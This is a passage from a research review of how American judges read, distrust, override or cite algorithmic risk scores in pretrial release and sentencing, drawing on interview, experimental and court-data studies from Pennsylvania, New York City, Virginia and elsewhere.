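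Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that experiments of this kind simplify the information a real judge has, but in their review they find that risk scores have at most modest effects on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions. The results for lay participants are also similar to those from Pennsylvania, where more than half of court officials' estimates stayed the same after they saw a score. It is therefore plausible that judges, too, often keep their first opinion. It is much less certain that they respond to the warning as lay participants do. They may know more about the instrument than a juror does, but they also see the same page of cautions in case after case and may stop reading it.

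The finding that a general warning does not help people recognise bad predictions is the most likely to carry over to judges, because the reason for it has little to do with legal training. Neither a judge nor a juror can tell from the five cautions which defendant's score is wrong. A judge may find out from something else in the file, such as an arrest recorded twice.

The lay experiments also left out the court's requirement that judges explain which other factors support the sentence. Having to write down reasons might make judges think harder about the score, or they might add reasons to a decision that the score had already influenced. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to also discuss the instrument's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. If they included what rate of reoffending they took a high score to mean, an appeal court could at least see whether they had misread it.

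## What judges say about scores when they are interviewed or observed

An experiment can show that a score left a judge's estimate unchanged, but usually not why, so several researchers have interviewed American judges or watched them at work. For the largest of these studies, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four big urban courts and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of those courts. Judges in these studies misread scores, distrusted them, or used them for purposes other than prediction, and some did more than one of these.

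### A tool that judges did not know they had

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced the sentencing instrument that a 2010 state law required. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials about the instrument, including 15 criminal court judges. Only two of the judges said they regularly looked at it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision.

The instrument gives a person up to 18 points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, then sorts people into low, typical and high risk of a new conviction within three years of leaving prison. The judge does not see the points or the risk category. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", which advises the judge to order a background report before sentencing. Otherwise it shows "NA". An earlier version displayed the score and how it compared with other people's,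 but the state's sentencing commission removed both after more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions.

The same two words therefore mark both the people least likely to reoffend and the people most likely to reoffend. One judge told Pruss that people may take the words as a sign of danger because they know the instrument as "the risk tool". The label was intended to help judges find people who could safely avoid prison, but it could then count against those people.

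Many judges had not read the label, and several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two judges had some false belief about the tool, for example that it displays a risk score or that the judge has to request it. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training, but more training might not have solved the problem, since judges may not give it their full attention. One was attending an online course in the background while talking to Pruss.

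The most common reason for ignoring the tool was that it seemed useless. It advises judges when to order a background report, and none of them wanted to change their habits. Some ordered a report for every trial case and others almost never did. Nearly half thought the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail.

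A judge can support risk assessment in general and still find a particular tool useless. Four of the 15 judges were outspoken supporters of other risk assessment tools, but only one of those four regularly consulted this one. More than half of the 15 wanted different information, such as how various sentences affect reoffending.

Pruss argues that courts should abandon risk assessment instruments, and she discloses that she has supported campaigns against such technology. The commission's own data support her main finding, since judges ordered reports at about the same rate before and after the tool was introduced. Her interviews are weaker evidence against instruments in general, because the one she studied does not show judges its score.

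### Hypothetical changes mistaken for real ones

One Pennsylvania judge wanted the tool to "show me the math". Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tried something similar in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* with eight state judges who already used the PSA. The judges, who averaged 16 years on the bench, thought aloud over video while deciding invented cases modelled on real ones from Iowa.

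For each case, a judge read the defendant's record, his PSA scores and a recommendation from A (release without conditions) to F (no release), then made a decision. The researchers then showed a counterfactual explanation, which lists changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. They searched for every such change that altered only one fact. The training example was a man aged 23 or older, arrested for public intoxication.

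| Change to his record | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | D: a meeting every two weeks |
| One recent missed court date instead of two or more | B: one phone call a month |
| No earlier sentence of incarceration | C: one meeting a month |
| Aged 21 or 22 | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge already pending | F: no release |

A judge could use this list to adjust the advice. Suppose she learns that the man missed two hearings, one of them because he was in hospital. If she thinks the hospital absence should not count, she can see that the recommendation would fall from D to B.

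But the judges took the list as new information about the defendant. One saw the line about a single missed court date and asked whether that was now the man's record. Another was confused because the man seemed to have both a better and a worse record than before. Several said the pending charge, which did not exist, might change their decision, and one wanted to know what it was. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who made this mistake in court might jail someone because of a conviction he does not have.

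All eight judges had correctly answered comprehension questions about such a list shortly beforehand, though half needed a second attempt at one question. After the first four judges misread the explanations, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the list back correctly, but they too misread it when deciding cases, so passing a test on how to read a display evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it properly.

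After the researchers clarified that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges generally ignored the list. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another felt even more certain of having made the right decision. In the published version of the study, Yacoby and colleagues report that the explanations did not change the judges' decisions.

They suspect that legal training is the reason. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, not what would have happened if he had a different criminal record. The explanations used counterfactual reasoning to describe how the instrument works, a purpose unfamiliar to lawyers.

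Another, simpler reason may be that some judges hardly relied on the recommendations, so an explanation was unlikely to change their decisions. One judge had "pretty much disregarded" the scores, and another admitted to never looking at them in court.

The judges' objection is also partly sound, because a hypothetical record doesn't change the real man's risk. But the list can show that he is close to a cut-off, where one fact makes a large difference to the recommended conditions. Only one judge described using it this way. On seeing a jump of several steps, this judge would ask why the PSA was so sensitive. If an old missed hearing made such a difference, it might be worth discussing with the lawyers.

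Eight judges and one style of display are not enough to show that explanations never help. A judge whom Esthappan's article calls Judge Brown said that when he sees a high score, he looks for what caused it and decides whether he agrees. Judges like him might prefer a list of the points the defendant's actual record earned.

### What judges mean by risk

When judges talk about risk, they often mean something broader than the three events that the PSA predicts. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed an unreported number of judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. These judges looked for earlier violence, weapons, injuries and the victim's account. They also wanted context for the record, such as whether a defendant who had missed several hearings had an addiction or mental illness. One judge associated risk with drug use, unstable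 housing and weak ties to the community, none of which the PSA counts.

Some of these facts may improve a prediction, while others concern how much harm the person could do. DeMichele and colleagues also found judges using criminal records to assess blame, which is a reason to punish someone rather than a prediction of what they will do.

A judge with this broader idea of risk can accept a score and still override the recommendation. One judge described people charged with public nuisance who pass through the courts repeatedly. The PSA rated them very high risk and the local framework recommended against release, which she thought counterproductive. She may have accepted that they were likely to miss court but thought that missing court was not harmful enough to justify jail. If so, her threshold for detention was higher than the framework's.

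In domestic violence cases, judges disagreed with the prediction itself. They wanted police reports, the couple's history and the victim's view of the danger. One judge in the think-aloud study considered the PSA "totally not valid" for such cases. A judge may know that the victim is terrified, which the PSA does not take into account.

Other remarks suggest that some judges misunderstand the scores. One judge, who struggled with releasing a man accused of burglary, took the data to mean that he "isn't coming back with another burglary". No PSA score means that, because the instrument predicts arrests for any crime, not burglary in particular, and even a low-risk defendant may be arrested again.

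Another judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. DeMichele and colleagues did not test these figures, which are hard to believe. In the New Mexico sample, someone who predicted that every defendant would come to court would have been right 76% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found, in a study of lay people, that adding a human to an instrument does not necessarily improve its predictions.

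Many judges in the three cities wanted to know more about how the PSA was developed and how often it is wrong. One judge wanted to see the percentage of people who succeed rather than the percentage who fail to appear.

### Doubts about the instrument, and confidence in oneself

About half of the judges in Pennsylvania worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Some also feared racial bias. In the three PSA cities, most judges thought an instrument that leaves out race would either reduce disparities or have no effect on them. The COMPAS dispute suggests this view is too optimistic. A few judges recognized that earlier convictions can carry the effects of unequal policing into the score.

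Judges' trust in the scores also depended on the people who prepared them. Esthappan found that judges were more sceptical in the southern court, where they hardly knew the pretrial officers, than in courts where they had closer relationships with them. Not knowing the officers is a sensible reason to worry about data entry, but it has no bearing on whether the instrument is calibrated.

Judges who praised the instruments often recommended them for other judges. The PSA's strongest supporters thought it ideal for younger colleagues and used it themselves mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. Experienced judges in Pennsylvania made similar remarks. Nine of the 15 told Pruss that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of them thought this applied to themselves. Seven thought they were better at sentencing than other judges.

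### Scores as justification

Judges can also use a score without believing it. The judges Esthappan interviewed had to get through long lists of cases quickly, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and answer to voters and newspapers. They tended to cite a score when it helped with one of these pressures and to pass over it when it didn't.

Judge Brown found scores most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file, so he relied on them most when he had little time to check them. He could tell from the score what the prosecutor was likely to ask for, which gave him one less thing to worry about.

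A score can also help a judge deflect blame. When a victim wants the defendant locked up and Judge Hall intends to release him, the judge sometimes tells the court that the risk assessment and the law guide the decision. He admitted that the score can serve as a justification. Judge Miller advised following the instrument for "somebody that you're going to give a [recognizance bond] to", meaning release on a promise to return. For other defendants, he thought, judges sometimes need to depart from it. On this account, the judge leans towards release before deciding how much weight to give the score.

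Most hearings Esthappan watched opened with the judge saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score did not support a decision, judges would say they had made it "despite" the score and add a brief moral comment on the case.

Judge Garcia disregarded both high and low scores. She described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. His long record had given him a high score and led to a recommendation for maximum conditions or electronic monitoring, which she refused to follow. She was also troubled that scores did not account for guns with extended magazines, which hold extra ammunition. Months later, Esthappan watched her handle six cases in half an hour with a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant faced a battery charge involving such a weapon, and his lawyer argued for release because his score was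 low. Judge Garcia interrupted to order detention and said that the charge outweighed the score.

She may think that a man with such a gun is more likely to be violent than his score indicates. Or she may accept the score but consider the possible harm so great that even a small risk justifies detention. Either reason could explain her decisions without assuming that they are strategic.

Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. They have an incentive to do so, because a judge can end up in the newspaper if a high-risk person they release commits a crime, whereas nobody notices when a low-risk person stays in jail unnecessarily. But not all the examples fit that conclusion, since Judge Hall cited scores in support of release and Judge Garcia ignored a high one to be lenient. Esthappan did not systematically measure how these practices affected release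 decisions, so we can't tell from the interviews whether harsh or lenient uses are more common.

### What judges say and what they do

Judges may not know how much a score influences them, and those who value their independence have a reason to understate it. Two judges in the think-aloud study said they relied mainly on the details of the case, but both then described deferring to the PSA. One did so when the recommendation was at either end of the scale, and the other did so for consistency when the disagreement was small. Esthappan studied four courts but could compare what judges said with what they did in only one.

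The judges who agreed to take part may also differ from those who did not. Pruss approached 86 judges and 17% accepted. She thinks those who accepted probably knew more about risk assessment than their colleagues, and some judges declined because they knew nothing about the tool. Ignorance is therefore probably even more common than her interviews suggest. A survey of Virginia judges also found gaps in their knowledge. The effect of volunteering on what judges say about trust is harder to guess. Judge Hall's admission is believable because it is unflattering, but it doesn't show how many judges do the same.

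Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and other researchers (2019) in which 63% of judges always or often agreed with pretrial scores, while 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with the recommendations but did not usually agree with the scores. Some may have reached the same decisions independently, and others may have wanted protection from blame.

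One judge in the think-aloud study often thought that the PSA's recommendations asked too much of defendants but followed them anyway, because the judge believed the court had asked judges to defer so that researchers could evaluate the instrument. One member of Yacoby and colleagues' team had attended the training and remembered a weaker message, that judges kept their discretion but nobody could evaluate the PSA if they never followed it. A count of how often judges follow the PSA would not distinguish this judge's compliance from trust in the instrument.

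## How well judges predict without a score: New York City's release decisions

A judge who overrides a risk score may be correcting a mistake or making one. Which is more likely depends on how well she predicts without the score. An instrument with an AUC of 0.7 puts about three in ten pairs of defendants in the wrong order, but a judge who would get four in ten wrong by herself could still learn from it.

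Judges could predict better or worse than a risk instrument. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges have more information, but that irrelevant things, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner, can sway them. They reviewed studies that compared the two and found mixed results.

Courts don't record judges' predictions, so researchers have to infer them from decisions to release or jail people. This is difficult because researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels, and because judges make some decisions for reasons other than risk.

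### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Both problems are smaller in New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) covers release decisions made there from 2008 to 2013. State law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so they had no legal reason to detain anyone as punishment or to prevent new crimes. Cases also went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges who worked the same courtroom and shift saw similar defendants on average, but some released far more of them than others.

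The city's Criminal Justice Agency already gave judges a simple recommendation based on a points scale. They had no tool comparable to the algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses facts that the judge also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record, but leaves out race, ethnicity and sex.

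In an invented example of how the researchers could compare judges with this algorithm, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 110 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 with the highest predicted risk | 800 | 90 |

The strict judge jails 100 more people than the lenient judge and prevents 25 missed court dates. If the algorithm had chosen which 100 of the lenient judge's releases to jail, jailing them would have prevented 45. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the algorithm chooses only from the 900 people the lenient judge released, and the court recorded what they did.

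This comparison can only simulate jailing more people than the lenient judge did. To simulate releasing people whom every judge might have jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved, based on released people with similar records.

In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no more crime. They use "crime" as shorthand, and for New York it mainly means missed court dates, the outcome the algorithm predicts.

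Such large gains were possible because judges often released people with a very high predicted risk. They released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. They also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. As a result, they could underestimate the risk of a defendant with a minor charge and a long history of missed hearings, and overestimate the risk of one with a serious charge and a clean record.

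The second part of that pattern has another possible explanation. A judge may know that a defendant facing a serious charge will come to court, but jail him because she fears that he will commit a violent crime or that releasing him will lead to a hostile newspaper story. New York law did not allow judges to jail defendants for these reasons, but some may have done so anyway.

The simulated gains also depend on using the algorithm's ranking to decide who goes to jail. In a digest of the research, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that even a perfect model would achieve nothing if judges were unwilling to use its predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested, among other things, warning judges who are about to release someone above the court's risk threshold.

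### What counts as a systematic mistake

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges' decisions. Rambachan (2024) argues in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that we can learn about judges' predictions from such a comparison only under strong assumptions: every judge must apply the same threshold to every defendant, and no judge can have better private information than another. Rambachan's method tests judges one at a time and lets their thresholds differ.

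In this work, a judge makes a "systematic prediction mistake" by misjudging the risk of whole groups of defendants with certain recorded characteristics. The term doesn't cover a wrong guess about a single defendant, or a pattern of decisions that could be explained by some threshold for release or by the judge's private information.

The test uses the same p and t as the earlier account of a judge's decision. Take defendants of the same race and age group, and assume that the judge has one threshold t for all of them. She releases those whose risk she puts at t or less. If her predictions are accurate, no more than a share t of the people she releases will miss court, whatever she learned about them in the courtroom. At least a share t of those she detains would have missed it. This must be true in every subgroup, so

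rate among people released from any subgroup ≤ t ≤ rate among people detained from any other.

Suppose the researcher sorts defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. The judge releases some people from the riskiest group, and 45% of them miss court. She also detains some people from the safest group, at most 25% of whom would have missed court if released. Her threshold would have to be at least 45% to justify the releases and at most 25% to justify the detentions, which is impossible.

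The 25% comes from a comparison with a more lenient judge. Suppose the first judge sees 100 people from the safest group and releases 80, of whom five miss court. The lenient judge sees 100 similar people and releases 95, of whom five miss court. Even if the five people the lenient judge detained would all have missed court, the total would be ten in 100. Because the two groups are similar, at most about ten of the first judge's 100 people would have missed court if she had released them all. Five of those ten are among the 80 she did release, so at most five of her 20 detainees, or 25%, would have missed court.

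In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a report from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied this test to the city's 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. The researchers repeated the test under four assumptions about which facts could change a judge's threshold.

| Facts that may change the threshold | Judges who failed | Judges who failed after correction |
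|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The correction is necessary because one or two of 25 judges would probably fail the test by chance. The claim that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes comes from the smallest corrected figure, five of the 25. Rambachan's article reports the same estimate but does not independently confirm it, because its New York results come from an earlier version of the Crime Lab report. Both studies also reuse the data that Kleinberg and colleagues analysed.

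A judge can pass the test and still predict poorly, because the test identifies only decisions that nothing she might have learned in court could justify.

Judges who failed tended to underreact to risk. Their decisions implied that they underestimated the difference in risk between the safest and riskiest defendants. For each of them, the largest contradiction involved the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth of defendants, and no judge failed when the researchers looked only at defendants in the middle. But those defendants differ less in risk, so contradictions are harder to find among them.

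The result depends most on the assumption about thresholds. Rambachan proves that if every fact about a defendant may change the threshold, any set of decisions is consistent with accurate prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig say that facts missing from the court data, such as family circumstances, could mislead them. Suppose a judge hates to jail parents, and parents miss court more often because they can't find childcare. She will knowingly release some high-risk people, and the test will count this as a prediction mistake. A judge whose threshold varies with her mood could also fail the test, even if she estimates every risk correctly.

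Changing the predicted event made a large difference in one case. When Rambachan and Ludwig defined it as either a missed court date or a new arrest, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. That figure is hard to interpret as error because the law required judges to ignore the risk of new crimes. When the researchers treated missed court dates, violent arrests and other arrests as separate concerns, at least 20% of the judges failed, as before.

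Rambachan also simulated handing decisions over to an algorithm, and measured the results by combining the rate of missed court dates with the rate of detention, assuming the worst about outcomes that nobody could observe. For judges who had failed the test, automating only the decisions about very safe and very risky defendants never worsened this measure and improved it by up to 20%. Automating all decisions could worsen it by up to 25%, depending on how much weight detention received. Better prediction for some defendants is therefore a poor reason to replace the judge in every case. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

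### Judges who see a score and override it

The New York studies suggest that a score could help many judges, but they don't show whether judges know when to ignore one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines that question in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. Judges there see two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation and the facts behind it. Release rates fall sharply at the point where the recommendation changes from release to detention, which shows that judges respond to it. They also override it often, for people with low scores as well as high ones.

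A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about a defendant's risk or because she has a different threshold for release. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% who had the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in her threshold would release the same people, so her released defendants would miss court or face a new arrest at the same rate. A different rate means that she ranks defendants better or worse than the algorithm does.

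Some of the people with low scores went to jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Chance again largely determined which judge heard a case. For people in a given range of scores, the researchers measured how misconduct rose with judges' leniency, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone in that range. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

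With it, the estimate was 90%. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Most judges in this city therefore made worse predictions when they overrode the score.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their politics, backgrounds and years of experience were similar to those of the rest, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm did not have.

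In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little on the warnings that pretrial officers sometimes add to the report. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges became more likely to jail other people with low scores, which did not improve their results.

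Part of the better judges' success may come from the conditions they set rather than from prediction. They were much more likely to order drug treatment or counselling in place of money bail. If those measures help people come to court, the defendants these judges released would have lower rates of misconduct even if the judges ranked defendants no better than the algorithm did.

The method also assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law in this city requires. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for each type of misconduct and for defendants of different races, ages and charges, so special concern about one of these probably doesn't explain the overrides. But judges do respond to other pressures. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just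 before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards their behavior returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges probably changed their decisions because they had more to lose from releasing the wrong person, not because they had learned anything new about the score.

New York's judges also override the city's newer release tool. According to Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, the Data Collaborative for Justice found that judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation of release when the defendant was Black. Judges may be overestimating Black defendants' risk or holding them to a stricter risk threshold. A comparison at equal release rates, like the one in the mid-Atlantic city, could help show which.

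### Differences between judges

Judges' experience made no visible difference to the quality of their overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, but *Judging Disparities* (Ash and Marangon 2024) found signs that experience matters at sentencing. Ash and Marangon built a risk score for about 900,000 Wisconsin cases and compared it with judges' decisions. Judges jailed people with high scores more often, and this pattern was stronger among experienced judges.

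Ash and Marangon think experience gives judges better information about risk. But their score depends heavily on earlier offences, and a sentencing judge may punish a repeat offender more because she thinks he deserves it. Experienced judges might instead be stricter about long criminal records.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simple rules can reproduce judges' decisions. It does not test whether the decisions were good. The study covers 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case the magistrate either recommended a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying first, or required cash bail.

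For each magistrate, the researchers searched for small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants. They first set aside the decisions that none of the good trees could reproduce, which were 2% to 33% of a magistrate's cases. Small trees then matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always guessing "cash bail" would have done nearly as well overall.

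Magistrates followed different rules. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Two magistrates with the same estimate of risk could disagree if their thresholds differed, so the figures don't show that either predicts badly. But magistrates with very different habits would be using the same score, and the same recommendation might correct one magistrate's error and make another's worse.

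Manchanda and colleagues also read the court records for a sample of the decisions the trees could not reproduce. Every decision in the sample involved an error in the data, a charge outside the county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not include. An instrument relying on the same database would also have lacked those facts.

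## Virginia and Kentucky after risk scores became law

Virginia has required a risk score in many felony sentencing cases since 2002, and Kentucky has required one for pretrial release decisions since 2011. Both states left the final decision to judges. In a brief about the two states, the law professor Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac (2018) warned that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

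### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the legislature wanted to divert a quarter of the lowest-risk people convicted of drug and property crimes to other punishments. It told a new sentencing commission to build an instrument to identify them. The commission tried the instrument in a few areas before introducing it statewide in July 2002.

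The instrument covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts whether a person will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points. If the total is below the cut-off, they tick the box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. For someone facing up to a year in jail, this means probation or another punishment without jail. Someone facing a longer prison term may get a short jail sentence instead.

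A judge can find the score by looking through the worksheets, but the worksheets don't include the rate of reoffending for that score. The commission wanted people in the low-risk group to have about an 85% chance of avoiding a new felony conviction for three years, but a judge who sees only the tick has to learn that figure elsewhere.

Virginia judges must explain in writing why they depart from the sentencing guidelines. Ignoring a tick that recommends an alternative sentence doesn't count as a departure, because the guidelines accept both the ordinary sentence and the alternative.

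### Following the recommendation

Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, examined the 8,443 eligible cases from fiscal year 2016.

| Result on the instrument | People | Received an alternative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off (low risk) | 3,396 | 42.2% |
| Above the cut-off | About 4,020 | 23.4% |
| No score on record | About 1,030 | 39.7% |

Low-risk people were more likely to receive an alternative, but most did not. About four in ten of the scored people who received an alternative were above the cut-off, so judges also diverted many people whom the instrument had not recommended. Almost half of those given an alternative still spent time in jail.

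The share of low-risk people given alternatives ranged from 7% for one judge to 85% for another. For people above the cut-off, the range was 0% to 60%, so some judges were more lenient with them than other judges were with low-risk people. A few of these extremes may come from judges with very few cases. But the share for low-risk people also ranged from 22% to 67% across Virginia's 31 judicial circuits, most of which contain several courts.

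Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges and received 85 replies. Eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the instrument. About half always or almost always considered its results, and another third usually did. About half gave it the same weight as their own experience, and roughly a third relied mainly on experience. One judge paid the worksheets very little attention and compared using them to visiting psychics.

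These answers show more familiarity than Pruss found in Pennsylvania, but judges who say they know an instrument may still misunderstand it. Virginia had given its judges almost no training on the subject.

Many judges had a practical reason for ignoring the recommendation. A judge who accepts that a man is low risk may still send him to jail if there is no treatment place for him. Seven in ten judges rated the treatment programmes and other alternatives in their area as less than adequate, and three-quarters said they would sentence differently if more were available. In one area, people waited 13 weeks for a first mental health interview. Court data also show that judges used alternatives more often where more mental health and drug treatment was available.

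Requiring written reasons might lead judges to follow the recommendation more often. Six in ten judges thought it would, but two-thirds opposed the requirement, several because of the extra paperwork.

### What the tick changed

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the instrument, but detected no resulting gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Most of the detailed figures below come from their 2019 working paper of the same title, and some from their *Online Appendix* (2023).

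Stevenson and Doleac first compared people whose scores were just below the cut-off with people just above it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, but only the first gets the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to it. This method, called regression discontinuity, would fail if officials adjusted scores to get certain people under the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of that, since people on either side were similar in age, race, criminal record and the sentence the guidelines recommended.

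People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In the appendix, the difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

The tick therefore affected sentences separately from the risk score. A judge can follow a recommendation without interpreting the score, perhaps because the recommendation makes leniency easier to defend. Some of the effect may also come from plea negotiations. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the lawyers have already agreed on, and prosecutors know the risk result when they negotiate.

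Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing sentences before and after July 2002. They subtracted the change among people the instrument didn't cover, to cancel out any general shift in sentencing. The appendix gives these estimates for about 64,600 cases.

| Outcome for eligible people | Rate before | Change due to the instrument | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
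| Jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

The legislature had wanted fewer people behind bars, but these figures suggest little or no such effect. They also make a worthwhile fall in reconvictions unlikely. The 2019 paper found weak evidence of a fall in new felony charges over five to seven years, but sentences in the same sample had become slightly longer, so the fall could have come from keeping people locked up.

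Incarceration stayed level because sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of people with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The instrument was meant only to reduce punishment, but judges and prosecutors seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a reason for a harsher sentence.

A judge can learn something from an empty box. Suppose 20% of all eligible people would be reconvicted, but only 12% of the quarter below the cut-off. The rate for everyone else is then (20% − 0.25 × 12%) / 0.75, or about 23%. A judge who had assumed 20% for everyone should therefore raise her estimate by nearly three points when the box is empty, but she would be wrong to read it as "high risk". We can't tell from the sentences judges imposed whether they made the small adjustment or the mistake.

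Virginia's separate risk instrument for sex offenders could change the sentencing recommendation only by raising the top of the range for people with high scores. People just above its first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. But average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the instrument was introduced in 2001, because judges became more lenient with people who scored low.

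Stevenson and Doleac prefer an explanation that several judges suggested to them. A judge who gives a short sentence for rape risks public fury if the man offends again, but she can cite a low score in her defense. On this explanation, the score makes leniency less risky for her without changing her estimate of how dangerous he is. Judges may instead have learned that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, but the form could hardly have taught them that, because it gave only a ranking and no rates of reoffending.

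### Young defendants

Departures from Virginia's instrument vary most clearly with age. Being under 30 adds 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison add nine, so young people often score too high for diversion. Among people with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, those under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely than older people to be rated low risk.

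Judges partly undid this. Among people with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older people. This was true on both sides of the low-risk cut-off, although judges diverted 44% of low-risk people and only 16% of the others.

A judge can treat young defendants more leniently than their risk scores suggest without misreading or doubting the scores. Suppose she accepts the instrument's predictions for two men convicted of the same theft, 25% for a 20-year-old and 22% for a 45-year-old. She thinks the younger man is less to blame because people his age are impulsive and easily led, so she would jail him only if his risk were above 30%, but she would jail the older man if his were above 20%. She therefore diverts the younger man and jails the older one, even though the younger man's risk is higher. A researcher who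 assumed that she used one threshold for everyone would wrongly conclude that she underestimates the risk of young people.

Stevenson and Doleac think this is roughly what happened. American courts have a long tradition of leniency towards the young, and every state has a separate juvenile system. Judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people than others with the same score, which could reflect sympathy. Departures from the recommendations were unrelated to a second risk prediction that the researchers built from the court data, so judges don't seem to have been correcting the instrument's errors, at least not errors those data could reveal.

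The sentences judges imposed can't prove this explanation on their own. Some judges may think a 20-year-old is less risky than his score suggests because a frightening day in court will be enough to keep him out of trouble. Others may fear that prison would make him worse. The evidence doesn't support that fear for people near the cut-off, since those who narrowly missed diversion were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. The estimates for people under 23 were similar but too imprecise to be conclusive. If they are right, leniency towards the young led to more crime, which judges may have thought acceptable.

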